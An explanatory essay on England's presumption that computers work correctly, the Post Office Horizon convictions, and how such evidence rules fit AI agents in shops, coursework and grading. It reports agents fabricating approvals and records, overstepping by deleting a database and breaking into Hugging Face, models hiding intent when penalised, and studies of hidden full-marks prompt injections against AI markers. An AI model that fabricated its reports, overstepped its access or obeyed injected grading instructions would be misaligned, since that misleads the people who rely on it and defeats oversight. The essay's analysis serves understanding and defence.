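In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing published by Bentham's Gaze and written by critics of the presumption, quotes the Commission's view that the section served "no useful purpose". Courts would instead apply an older presumption that "mechanical instruments", which the Commission took to include computers, were working properly at the relevant time.

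The Commission asked how defendants could produce evidence of a malfunction "without any knowledge of the working of the machine". It answered that courts would demand very little from a defendant who could not be expected to produce more, and most of those it consulted agreed that this would be fair. Parliament repealed section 69 through the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and the presumption replaced it in 2000.

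Critics have since argued that the Commission misunderstood the computing sources it cited. The comparison with mechanical instruments is weak. Bentham's Gaze points out that most computer failures are software failures, and a bug can look like normal behaviour. A program may add up correctly for years and go wrong only when a user presses two keys in an unusual order.

### How Horizon shortfalls became criminal charges

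The Post Office introduced its Horizon accounting system in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract, entered sales, payments and deliveries of cash. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office generally demanded the money.

A bug at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland shows how Horizon could create a shortfall. In 2015 a subpostmaster recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen appeared to freeze, so she pressed the key three more times, and Horizon recorded another £8,000 each time. It then showed £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short although nobody had taken anything.

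Subpostmasters had to balance their accounts at the end of each trading period. Some covered shortfalls with their own savings. Others declared that they had the cash Horizon expected, to keep their branches open. These false declarations gave the Post Office grounds to allege false accounting, and it used the shortfalls as evidence of theft. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, faced a shortfall of about £36,000. She pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office dropped the theft charge.

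Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting based on evidence from Horizon, according to the Law Gazette. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also decided whom to charge and what evidence to disclose.

### Why defendants could not rebut the presumption

In principle, a little evidence of a fault would have been enough to rebut the presumption. But the useful evidence, such as records of known errors, belonged to the Post Office and to Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon. Bentham's Gaze explains that people who challenge a computer record are unlikely to know which documents would reveal an error, so they cannot ask for them. Judges also often refuse to order disclosure when computer evidence is in dispute, according to IALS's *recommendations for the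 probity of computer evidence* (2020).

Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly sought Horizon data before her 2010 trial, but a jury convicted her of theft. In a civil case, Lee Castleton challenged a shortfall of about £26,000 without a lawyer and lost. The court ordered him to pay costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him and gave other subpostmasters good reason not to challenge shortfalls in court.

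A court properly examined Horizon only after 555 claimants sued the Post Office as a group. In *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)*, decided in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had created false shortfalls many times. He described the first version of Horizon as "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that some of these could look as if the branch had made them.

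The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including those of Hamilton and Misra. Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once. Nobody covered by the Act had to appeal or prove that a bug had caused their shortfall.

The Act does not cover Capture, an earlier accounting program that branches ran from floppy disks. In June 2026, while the Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a Capture conviction, an influential group told it that there was a clear case that the Capture convictions were unsafe (Flinders, 2026, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*).

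### Was the presumption to blame?

Bentham's Gaze says that the Post Office relied on the presumption in its prosecutions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. Both accounts can be right, because the presumption saves prosecutors from having to prove that the computer worked, even if they never mention it.

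But it was probably not the main cause. The Court of Appeal based its 2021 decision on the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose. If section 69 had still applied, the Post Office could have called a confident witness to say that Horizon was working, much as the store detective did in *Shephard*. A defendant without the error records would have struggled to contradict that witness.

Section 69 and the presumption also both concern whether a computer was working, which may not settle whether a particular shortfall it reported was real. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month and the software is right 99.9% of the time. It will make 120 errors in 120,000 balances each year. If all of these appear as shortfalls, and 40 other branches have shortfalls because of theft, then 120 of the 160 shortfalls (75%) are false. A witness could honestly say that the system almost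 always works even though most of the people it implicated were innocent.

### The argument over reform

The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence from January to April 2025. It proposed that any reform should cover evidence "generated by software", including AI, but exclude evidence that a device merely records. The reform would therefore cover Horizon's accounts but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings.

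BCS, the professional body for computing, called the presumption increasingly unfit, as quoted in Computer Weekly. The Law Society asked for clear definitions, regular reviews and disclosure, according to New Law Journal's *Computers not flawless, says Law Society* (2025). The opposing concern is the burden on prosecutors. In *‘Hard Cases Make Bad Laws’*, the law firm EMM Legal said the consultation could lead to one of the biggest changes to prosecutors' obligations in a generation. *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), by CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, expected the burden to ease once courts had settled what proof they required.

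In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* records her argument that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that defendants faced "an enormous obstacle". But she warned, in Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), that such a broad amendment could bring the criminal courts "to a standstill". Section 69 would now apply to text messages, GP records and printouts from the police national computer.

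This objection is strong against the 1984 wording but weak against reform in general. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment and returned in March with a narrower version, which Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) sets out. The new version would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. A court would have had to satisfy itself that any other computer evidence was reliable, so a driver who accepted a printout of her licence record would have caused no extra work.

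After meeting Levitt, Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for subpostmasters, believed she wanted to use the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. These rules govern how criminal courts handle cases, and a committee can change them without a new Act. He also relayed her summary of foreign law, which said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires formal testing, and India has a strict statutory process. He said these requirements had not stopped the courts there from functioning, but it is hard to tell from such a short summary how strictly judges apply them.

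Chakrabarti also withdrew the second amendment, trusting the minister to continue the work. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, called the rules route a "quick fix" and asked for a fuller review of the presumption later, according to Parallel Parliament. Rules could help defendants obtain documents, which may matter more than the presumption, but courts would still start by assuming the computer was right.

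### The law in December 2026

The presumption still applies. The Victims and Courts Act 2026 became law without either amendment.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026) do not change the presumption either. Most of them came into force on 5 October. They deal with matters such as sentencing hearings, arrest warrants and the costs of private prosecutions, and contain nothing about the reliability of computer evidence. Their reference to "section 69" could mislead readers following this debate, but it means section 69 of the Courts Act 2003, which gives the committee its power to make rules.

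### When an agent writes the log

Suppose an AI agent balances the shop's till every night using the manager's login. One night it finds £5,000 missing and cannot explain why. To make the figures match, it posts a £5,000 refund and writes in its log that the manager approved it, though she knows nothing about it. The shop now has missing money and a false entry in her name, which is roughly the evidence the Post Office had against many subpostmasters.

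This example is invented, and how a court would treat the log is debatable. People might call any of three records "the log", so it helps to separate them first.

| Record | What it is good evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The accounting system's entry | A refund went through at 2.14 am under the manager's login | Who or what requested it |
| A server's record of the agent's commands | What the agent did, and in what order | Why it did so |
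| The agent's written account | The agent produced these words | Whether the words are true |

The presumption suits the first two records fairly well if the agent could not edit them, because a server that stores commands is ordinary software. Investigators reconstructed OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face from thousands of recorded actions, without having to trust the agents' explanations.

The third record is much weaker. The computer may have saved every word at the correct time even if the manager approved nothing. Models have produced such false accounts in tests. Kimi, for example, invented a centrifuge speed and wrote that it came from a comparison with the literature. A court that presumed the computer was "operating correctly" might conclude that the manager had approved the refund, although correct storage is no evidence that she did.

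Technical protection against tampering would not solve this. Like the signature on a payment mandate, it can prove that nobody has altered the agent's sentence since 2.14 am, but not that the sentence was true when the agent wrote it.

The manager's lawyer could reply that an agent which invents approvals is not operating correctly. Published tests showing that the same model fabricates records might be enough to rebut the presumption, especially if courts demand as little from defendants as the Law Commission expected. The prosecution would then have to prove to the criminal standard that the log is reliable, which may be nearly impossible because running the agent again might produce a different result. A manager who really did steal the money and told the agent to cover it up could make the same argument.

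English hearsay law, which restricts the use of statements made outside court, does not settle the matter. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 defines a statement as something a person makes, although Lord Arbuthnot argues in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions* (2026) that evidence derived from a computer is hearsay. Section 129 covers representations made "otherwise than by a person". If their accuracy depends on information that a person supplied, the prosecution must prove that the information was accurate. This could protect the manager if the log supposedly records something she told the agent. But if the agent made up the approval, nobody supplied any information, and it is unclear whether the section applies.

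Restoring section 69 would probably not help much either, because a witness could truthfully say that the computer had no fault. Chakrabarti's second amendment would have suited agents better, since it concerned the reliability of the evidence as well as the condition of the machine. The Ministry's proposed boundary is harder to apply because it would exclude emails between people, and a message that an agent writes and sends from the manager's account looks just like one.

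### Which documents the manager would need

Bentham's Gaze proposes a two-stage process for when someone reasonably challenges important computer evidence. First, the party relying on the evidence discloses documents that a well-run organisation should already have, including records of known bugs, audit reports and evidence that it controls changes to the system. If these documents reveal problems or are missing, a more detailed examination follows.

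This would have helped subpostmasters a great deal, because Fujitsu had records of Horizon's errors. It would help the shop manager less, because an agent's false entry may be a single event that nobody has recorded as a bug. Her lawyer would also need the agent's instructions, the model version, everything the agent read that night and the server's record of its commands. Many companies may not keep all of this, and courts could reasonably give little weight to an agent's log if the company has discarded the rest.

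These documents matter even more because the agent used the manager's login. The accounting entry would look the same whether she posted the refund herself, she told the agent to post it, the agent posted it unprompted, or the agent obeyed hidden text in a supplier's email. Her instructions to the agent would help to show whether she had asked for the refund, and the email would help to show whether hidden text had prompted it. If the agent had its own login, the entry would at least show that she had not posted the refund herself.

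That would not clear her completely, because she could still have told the agent to post the refund. But false accounting requires dishonesty, and a refund that the agent posted without being told to is no evidence that she was dishonest.

### The United States

US federal courts have no directly equivalent presumption. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers a computer record must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims. One way is to describe the system and show that it "produces an accurate result". The threshold is low, although the rule sounds stricter than English law. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person certify an electronic record in writing, so the party often needs no witness in court. An engineer could honestly certify the shop's logging system even though the sentence it stored was false,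 because the system stored that sentence accurately.

Proposed Rule 707 would add a stricter test for some machine output. It would apply when a party offers output without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a human would have to satisfy the rule on experts. The court could admit the output only if it rested on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. Critics worry that the rule could encourage parties to offer machine analysis without an expert whom the other side can question.

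The federal judiciary's rules committee published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force. It needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress has time to block it, so on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. Ontario may move sooner. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and expected to release the text in November.

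Rule 707 would probably cover only part of what the shop's agent might write. If the agent analysed a year of refunds and concluded that the pattern indicated theft, the court would have to examine the agent's methods, because a human would need expertise to give that evidence. The statement "The manager approved the refund" requires no expertise, so Rule 707 would not cover it if the agent wrote it. A human who said it in court would testify as an ordinary witness, under oath and subject to cross-examination. With only the agent's statement, the manager's lawyer would have nobody to cross-examine.

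## Coursework and grading: who did the work and who marked it

Universities also rely on computer records, usually without thinking of them as evidence. An online course runs on a platform that hosts the lectures, quizzes and assignments, and records each student's logins, page views and submissions. If a student logs in every week, opens the readings and submits the work, the university assumes that the student took the course. It also assumes that whoever marks the work applies only the marking criteria.

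Suppose 200 students take an online history course with ten quizzes and five short essays. A student could have an AI agent take the quizzes and write the essays, and the lecturer could have an AI model mark them.

### An agent called Einstein

In February 2026, Companion launched Einstein, an agent for university students who use Canvas, one of the most popular course platforms. The UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026), which reprints part of an Inside Higher Ed report, quotes the product website's claim that Einstein would log in every day, watch lectures, write papers, join discussions and submit homework. Students only had to provide their Canvas login.

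In *Is Schoolwork Optional Now?* (The Atlantic, 2026), a reporter had an AI agent take a free, self-paced statistics course. The agent completed all eight modules and seven quizzes in less than an hour and earned a perfect score, although it took one quiz 15 times. The reporter had hardly looked at the course website. This is good evidence that an agent can finish a simple course alone, but a university lecturer might allow only one attempt at each quiz and would probably read any essays.

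AI may have little trouble with essays. *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says* (Spitalniak, 2026) describes the conclusions of a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the assignments are presumably harder than most.

Advait Paliwal, who created Einstein, said he wanted to alert educators to what AI could already do. He took it down on 26 February after several cease-and-desist letters, including one from Instructure, which owns Canvas, and one from the firm that licenses Albert Einstein's name. Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns* (2026) reports that the trademark issue appeared to have ended the product.

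Although Einstein was removed, other AI agents can still complete coursework. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills describes testing Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, in a free Canvas account, where it went straight to completing quizzes. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* cites a demonstration in which OpenAI's agent found out what was due in a Canvas course, then completed a quiz and a short written task.

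This is delegated misconduct, in which the agent obeys a student who wants something the university forbids. Making agents follow instructions more faithfully would not help, because a perfectly obedient agent would still submit the essay. Mills suggests that AI companies could tell their agents not to complete work while logged into a student's account. That would stop casual use, but a determined student could switch to an agent without the restriction.

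Paliwal defends the idea behind Einstein by comparing students to horses, which no longer had to pull carriages once cars arrived. Mills replies, in 404 Media's *What’s the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*, that agents like Einstein also harm students who do their own work online. Many of these students have jobs and families and can't attend classes in person, and their qualifications are worth less if employers stop trusting online courses. The reply is strong because Paliwal's argument covers only students who choose to use the agent.

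### What the platform can detect

Passwords and codes sent to a phone stop strangers from using an account without its owner's consent. A student who uses an agent has consented, and can give it both the password and the code. EDUCAUSE's *Hotline* (2026), an advice column for university technology staff, calls these checks necessary for protecting accounts but says they will not prevent cheating.

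In *Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*, a Canvas user asked Instructure to let universities block agents they had not approved. Instructure suggested that universities stop students from creating the keys that let programs connect directly to Canvas, use exam supervision tools from Instructure's partners, and set assignments that are harder to hand to AI. Restricting the keys is sensible, but it does not stop an agent that opens Canvas in a browser and clicks the same buttons as the student.

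Blackboard's *The Latest Front in the Battle for Academic Integrity* says that no platform, including its own, can reliably detect an agent. In June 2026, EdTech Magazine's *What Can Higher Ed IT Do About the Agentic AI Cheating Crisis?* reached the same conclusion about every major platform.

Cursive, a company that sells detection tools, argues in *Yes You Can Detect AI Agents in Your LMS* that standard logs cannot distinguish a student from an agent but more detailed logs can. For example, an agent may move the mouse differently from a person. Cursive says its tool still worked when testers told the agent to act like a human, though it admits that the tool is not infallible.

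Blackboard and Cursive disagree less than it seems. Blackboard says detection is unreliable with current technology, and Cursive claims only that it is possible with more data. Both also have commercial interests. If Blackboard admitted that detection was possible, universities would expect Blackboard to provide it.

Even a fairly accurate detector would flag many honest students. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of the quizzes that students take themselves. A student who takes ten quizzes then has a 9.6% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99^10), so in a course of 200 honest students, about 19 would be flagged. This assumes that errors occur at random. In practice they might repeatedly affect the same few people, such as a student with a disability who uses a keyboard instead of a mouse.

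EDUCAUSE expects such tools to return "maybe" more often than "definitely", so a flag is a reasonable basis for talking to a student but a poor one for a penalty. The digital rights group EFF made a similar complaint about ordinary Canvas logs, which some schools had used to accuse students of cheating. A student who disputes a log faces much the same difficulty as the subpostmasters did, because someone else controls the software and the records.

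Universities may have more success by warning students that giving an AI agent their Canvas login puts the students themselves at risk. The login often also opens a student's email, course registration and financial aid, and the agent's provider could leak it. The University of Iowa's *Awareness of Agentic AI* notes that sharing the login also breaks the university's rules and exposes classmates' discussion posts. The university could discipline a student for sharing it without proving who wrote the essays, but it would still need evidence that the student had shared it.

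### Hidden instructions to the marker

Lecturers usually mark with a rubric, a list of criteria with the marks available for each. An AI model might award full marks because the student asked for them in the essay, which a human marker would not do, even if tired or biased. This is prompt injection again, with the student as the attacker. Authors have tried the same trick on AI reviewers of scientific papers.

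Researchers at the Wharton School tested how well adding an instruction to give full marks to a paper works on AI markers. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) had AI models mark 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers on five criteria, for a total of up to 10 points. The models marked each paper in its original form and in six altered versions, each with a short or long instruction in one of three positions in the text. Each model marked every version ten times, for roughly 40,000 markings across the whole study.

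| Model | Effect of the hidden instructions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Close to zero in almost all conditions |
| GPT-5.2 | Too small to matter in practice |
| Gemini 3 Pro | More than 10 percentage points for long instructions in some positions in the longer papers |
| GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model | Nearly 20 percentage points on average |

On this scale, 20 percentage points is two marks out of ten. The average increase across the three more capable models was 2.6 points, about a quarter of a mark. So most of the recent models resisted, but a university using Gemini 3 Pro might have missed the problem if it had tested only short papers.

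The models almost never mentioned the hidden text. The three more capable ones did so in 1.4% of trials, and GPT-4o mini never did. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted the hidden text best but mentioned it in only 0.1% of its trials. A lecturer who used it would get a fair mark without learning that the student had tried to cheat. If the university later switched to a cheaper model, the same student could try again and succeed.

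Checking the essay for hidden text before it goes to the model would help. An ordinary program could compare the words in the file with the words visible on the page and report any difference. This check would miss an instruction in plain view, but a lecturer who read the essay would see it.

### Why another study found more success

Two months later, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) reached a more worrying conclusion in *Important You should give me full credits!*. They collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in chemistry, earth science, artificial intelligence and essay writing. Five AI models marked the answers with and without added text meant to raise the score. On average, 56.9% of these attacks succeeded.

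The choice of models explains part of the difference. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models, which were among the easiest to fool. Most of these five models are cheaper and less capable than the main models in the Wharton study. The studies largely agree where they overlap. Claude resisted best in both, and GPT-4o mini was as vulnerable in the Wharton study as Li and colleagues' results suggest.

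Li and colleagues also used stronger attacks than Wanjura and colleagues, who used only simple instructions and warned that more sophisticated attacks might do better. Li's team used handwritten instructions, instructions that another AI model had improved by trial and error, and sets of invented marking examples in which every answer received full marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a higher score in fewer than 10% of cases under the first two methods, but was much more vulnerable to the invented examples.

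The two studies also measured different things. The Wharton figures are average changes in score, whereas Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the score rose at all. Some scores will rise by chance if a model's marks vary between attempts. For example, if a model is equally likely to give an essay 6 or 7, marking the unaltered essay twice would produce a higher second mark 25% of the time. Claude's results suggest that this matters, because some attacks counted as successes even where its average marks fell. But chance cannot explain most of the 56.9%, since many of the average increases were large.

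The length of the work may matter too, but short answers are not always riskier. Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable in the longer papers, even though an added paragraph could have more influence in a short answer, where it makes up more of the text.

For the history course, the Wharton study applies better when a student pastes a crude instruction into an essay that a leading model will mark. If a university uses a cheap model to mark thousands of short answers, Li and colleagues' study is more relevant, especially if students share methods that work.

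Li and colleagues also tested two defences. Warning the marking model about manipulation changed honest students' scores by less than 1%, but most models still raised the score in over 30% of attacks. Screening answers with a separate program before marking worked much better. The best program caught 94% of the handwritten instructions and 78% of the invented examples, with few false alarms. A word limit would probably stop many of the invented examples, because a student has to add dozens of them to a short answer.

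A lecturer's agent could also go wrong without an attack. The University of Missouri System mentions a case in which Comet reportedly logged into Canvas and began marking work and writing feedback without being asked. The account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of overreach, but it is plausible because a lecturer's login permits marking and Canvas cannot detect whether the lecturer wanted it.

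### Repeatable marks and correct marks

An AI marker can ignore hidden instructions and still give the wrong mark. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a study of 50 undergraduate bioscience essays. Two versions of ChatGPT marked the essays against seven criteria, using four sets of instructions. The researchers then compared the results with the original human marks.

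In all but one case, the AI gave higher marks on average than the human markers. It marked weak essays higher and strong ones lower than they did, and agreed with them most on essays in the middle. In one case the marks differed by 40 out of 100. But when ChatGPT marked the same essay again with the same instructions, it usually gave a similar mark.

That consistency is easy to mistake for accuracy. A lecturer might check an AI marker by giving it the same essay twice, but a program that awarded 63 to every essay would pass this check. The table uses invented marks to show the problem. A first, the top class of degree in the UK, starts at 70.

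| Essay | Human mark | AI mark, same on every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 58 |
| B | 55 | 60 |
| C | 62 | 63 |
| D | 70 | 66 |
| E | 80 | 69 |

The averages are 62.4 and 63.2, so a department that compared only averages would see almost no difference, even though D and E have lost their firsts and A has gained 13 marks. Repeating the marking and averaging the results would not correct these errors, because averaging removes random variation but not a tendency to push every essay towards the middle.

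The study is less damning than it first appears, because human marks can also be wrong. Suppose a lecturer gives an essay 45 when most colleagues would give it 52. A second marker would probably give it a higher mark. For the same reason, a second marker will tend to lower some of the highest marks. Part of the pattern would therefore appear even if the second marker were human. To find out how much, the researchers would need a second lecturer to mark the same 50 essays without seeing the original marks. Errors in the human marks would not explain why the AI's marks were higher on average.

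The researchers acknowledge that human markers vary, and suggest that AI might do better with specific descriptions of each mark range instead of words such as "good" and "excellent". One of them, William Kay of Cardiff University, advises against using AI to assign marks to extended written work for now. That seems right for final marks, but a lecturer could still use AI to find essays that need a second look, because a large difference between the lecturer's mark and the AI's is worth investigating whichever is wrong.

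### Supervised exams

A supervised paper exam protects against AI agents without anyone having to detect them. The student sits in a room without a computer, and the supervisor checks the student's identity. Collecting phones is no longer enough, since the University of Iowa already tells lecturers to warn students about AI glasses.

The main drawback of supervised exams is that some students cannot attend them. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a return to supervised or handwritten exams would particularly affect working adults, students with disabilities and people who depend on online courses. Mills reports that 57% of the courses offered by California's community colleges in 2023 were fully online. Exams also test less of what a history student should learn, because nobody can research and revise an essay in two hours.

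Exams at home are a compromise because a lockdown browser stops the student from opening other programs on one computer but not from using another.

Universities may also be slow to change how they assess students, while an agent can gain new abilities several times in a year. Spitalniak reports that the MIT committee wants lecturers to be able to update courses without "multi-committee, year-long review processes".

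### Oral checks

A lecturer can ask a student to explain their essay in conversation. This tests understanding directly and suits online courses better than an exam. A student who let an agent write the essay could still study it beforehand, but would at least learn some history by doing so.

Questioning each of the 200 students for ten minutes would take about 33 hours for one essay and 167 hours for all five. If the lecturer instead questions 20 students chosen at random after each essay, the total is about 17 hours, and a student who uses an agent for all five has a 41% chance of being questioned at least once (1 − 0.9^5). That may deter many students, because they could lose their degrees. The lecturer should allow for students who explain their own essays badly because they are nervous or working in a second language.

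A live conversation is better than a recording. The University of Missouri System recommends recorded explanations of under five minutes, which students can make whenever they are free, but Mills points out that AI can now generate audio and video too. Even a live video call may need a check, and Josh Callahan, head of information security at California State University, suggests asking students to hold three fingers in front of their faces, which can reveal a false face laid over the real one.

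Drafts are weaker evidence than either, because an agent can write a rough first draft and then improve it. Mills thinks an agent could complete much of her own online writing course, even though it includes many assignments about the writing process.

### Double marking and appeals

In double marking, two people mark the same essay independently and then settle any large difference. Using two copies of one AI model would save time but provide little extra checking, because both would probably give strong essays marks too close to the middle. A human second marker is much more likely to notice this, provided they do not see the AI's mark first.

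If an essay takes 15 minutes to mark, marking all 200 a second time takes 50 hours, which would use up most of the time the AI saved. A random sample of 40 takes ten hours and should reveal a consistent bias. The sample needs to be random because rechecking only fails and firsts would have missed all five essays in the table, none of which the AI marked as a fail or a first.

Appeals let students challenge a mark, and they cost the university nothing until somebody uses them. But they correct only marks that are too low. The student who wrote essay E may appeal against a 69, especially since a first is one mark away. The student who wrote essay A has no reason to complain about 13 extra marks, nor does anyone whose hidden instruction worked.

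An appeal also does little good if the university runs the same model again, since the model will probably return the same 69. A lecturer has to read the essay afresh. The university should keep the rubric, the instructions and the model version, so that if an appeal exposes a bias, it can find the other students whose marks the same version lowered.

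## Can controls made for people be extended to agents?

Universities are mostly adapting existing controls, such as second marking and oral exams. Some executives and researchers think other organisations can do the same with permissions, reviewers and logs. Others think these controls are much less effective on agents because an agent has nothing to lose. Some lawyers would make the person or company that uses an agent pay for any damage it causes, and let them decide how to prevent it.

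Two incidents are good tests of these positions because different parties suffered the harm. PocketOS lost its database when its own coding agent deleted it, while OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test.

### Extending existing controls

Companies restrict and check a clerk's work without knowing whether the clerk is dishonest, careless or easily fooled. Reid and colleagues treat agents as another kind of imperfect actor, so that companies can extend many of these practices to them instead of inventing new ones.

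In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposes that companies treat advanced AI models as insider risks. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* quotes a definition of insider risk as the danger that someone will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. Apollo wants the US government to adapt established measures, such as continuous evaluation and monitoring, to the models it uses. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* is a little more cautious, saying that some methods for managing human insiders also apply to AI.

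Nadella argues, without claiming that models are malicious, that any capable actor with access to important systems can make a mistake or be compromised by an attacker. A company therefore has to plan for harm without knowing its cause, which favours existing controls that work whatever the cause, such as narrow permissions.

Nadella says the controls have to sit outside the model. He traces this to a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He also wants tamper-proof records of every meaningful action and a way for an authorised person to stop a model mid-task. Microsoft sells security software, so it could profit from this advice, but the principle is much older than AI agents.

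At PocketOS, a token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and a confirmation request from Railway, the hosting company, probably would have too. Both are ordinary controls outside the model.

Other controls need more adaptation. Suppose an agent that enters invoices is not allowed to release payments but can send requests to an agent that is. If the second agent treats every request as approved, the first can get a payment released. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. It also happens among people, for example when someone tells a colleague that the boss has already agreed. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at each sensitive step and having a named person answer for each agent, as a manager answers for staff.

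Human reviewers need a limit on their workload. Suppose a reviewer can check 200 invoices a day properly, but an agent processes 5,000. If the company sends the reviewer only the 3% that are unusually large or change a supplier's bank details, the reviewer has 150 to check. Reid and colleagues suggest slowing or pausing agents when the queue grows too long, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors on a quiet day but only nine on a busy one, the limit is too high.

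Replacing the reviewer with a second model is riskier. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although the figure does not show how often both are wrong.

Using models from different companies helps only partly. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

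The Hugging Face break-in is a harder test for this position, because OpenAI already had logs, a monitoring tool and staff who could stop the agents. An emergency brake would have changed the outcome only if somebody had used it before the break-in. An internal team noticed warning signs in late May, but no adequate response followed, and staff let the agents continue after another warning on 27 June. OpenAI lacked clear rules about when to escalate a warning and when to stop the agents. Its new 30-minute rule makes stopping the default when responders cannot clear an alert. Extending a human control to agents may therefore mean changing what happens when staff are unsure whether to stop them.

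### Controls that depend on consequences

DeBardeleben supports most of these controls but says they do not make an agent accountable the way an employee is, because the people and organisations around the agent bear the consequences of any harm.

An agent can predict the consequences of its actions, but it does not bear them. It may predict that recording a $3,000 mismatch as a delivery charge will mislead the auditor, and do it anyway because its task is to clear the backlog. A clerk who made the same prediction would also consider the risk of being fired.

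Some controls work only on people who mind getting caught. A company can identify them by asking whether each control would still work on somebody who did not mind. A spending limit would still work. A log would help investigators but would not deter that person, and a signed promise would do very little.

In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) looked for signs of deterrence in real incidents and tests. They compared 11 families of criminological theory with 18 incidents documented between February and September 2026. They found nothing in the incidents that matched classical deterrence theory, which says that people avoid crime because they expect punishment.

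Follow-up experiments partly supported a version of deterrence theory based on what an actor believes about being watched. Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when the testers said that no outside observer would see its answers. This is not encouraging for deterrence, because expecting to be observed made the model less candid.

Lemieux and Abouzeid found a more useful comparison in restrictive deterrence, where offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend. A drug dealer, for example, might learn to recognise undercover police instead of quitting. Developers can penalise a model's output in training by adjusting the model to make similar output less likely. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised "bad thoughts" in models' written reasoning. The models learned to hide their intent and continued to misbehave.

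This is only an analogy, since nobody has shown that training works on a model the way fear of punishment works on a person. But it gives developers a good reason not to train a model on the same signals they use to catch misconduct.

Developers might one day build agents that respond to threats, perhaps by giving them a lasting interest in continuing to run. DeBardeleben warns that such an agent could resist shutdown or conceal its defects to keep its authority. Employees may hide mistakes for the same reason, but a company has little to gain from building software that does so too.

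Theories about opportunity matched the incidents better than theories about motive. Routine activity theory says that a crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. Later versions add a handler, who restrains the offender, and a place manager, who controls the setting. In a warehouse, the guardian might be a security guard, the handler a supervisor, and the place manager the building's owner. The theory does not need to explain why the offender acts, so it can apply to software without any claim about the software's inner life.

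The table applies these roles to both incidents. The Hugging Face column follows Lemieux and Abouzeid's analysis, and the PocketOS column extends it.

| Role | PocketOS deletion | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Handler, who restrains the agent | Relied on a written instruction that the agent did not follow | Ran no monitor of the agents' reasoning |
| Place manager, who controls the setting | Left a powerful token in a file the agent could read | Ran a software store through which agents reached the internet |
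| Guardian, who protects the target | Carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation | Detected signs of the attack but did not alert on-call staff |

Properly filling any one of these roles might have prevented or limited the harm. In the PocketOS case, the guardian was best placed to do this, because Railway could have stopped the deletion whatever the agent did beforehand. In the Hugging Face case, an earlier pause by the handler would have protected a company that did not know about the test.

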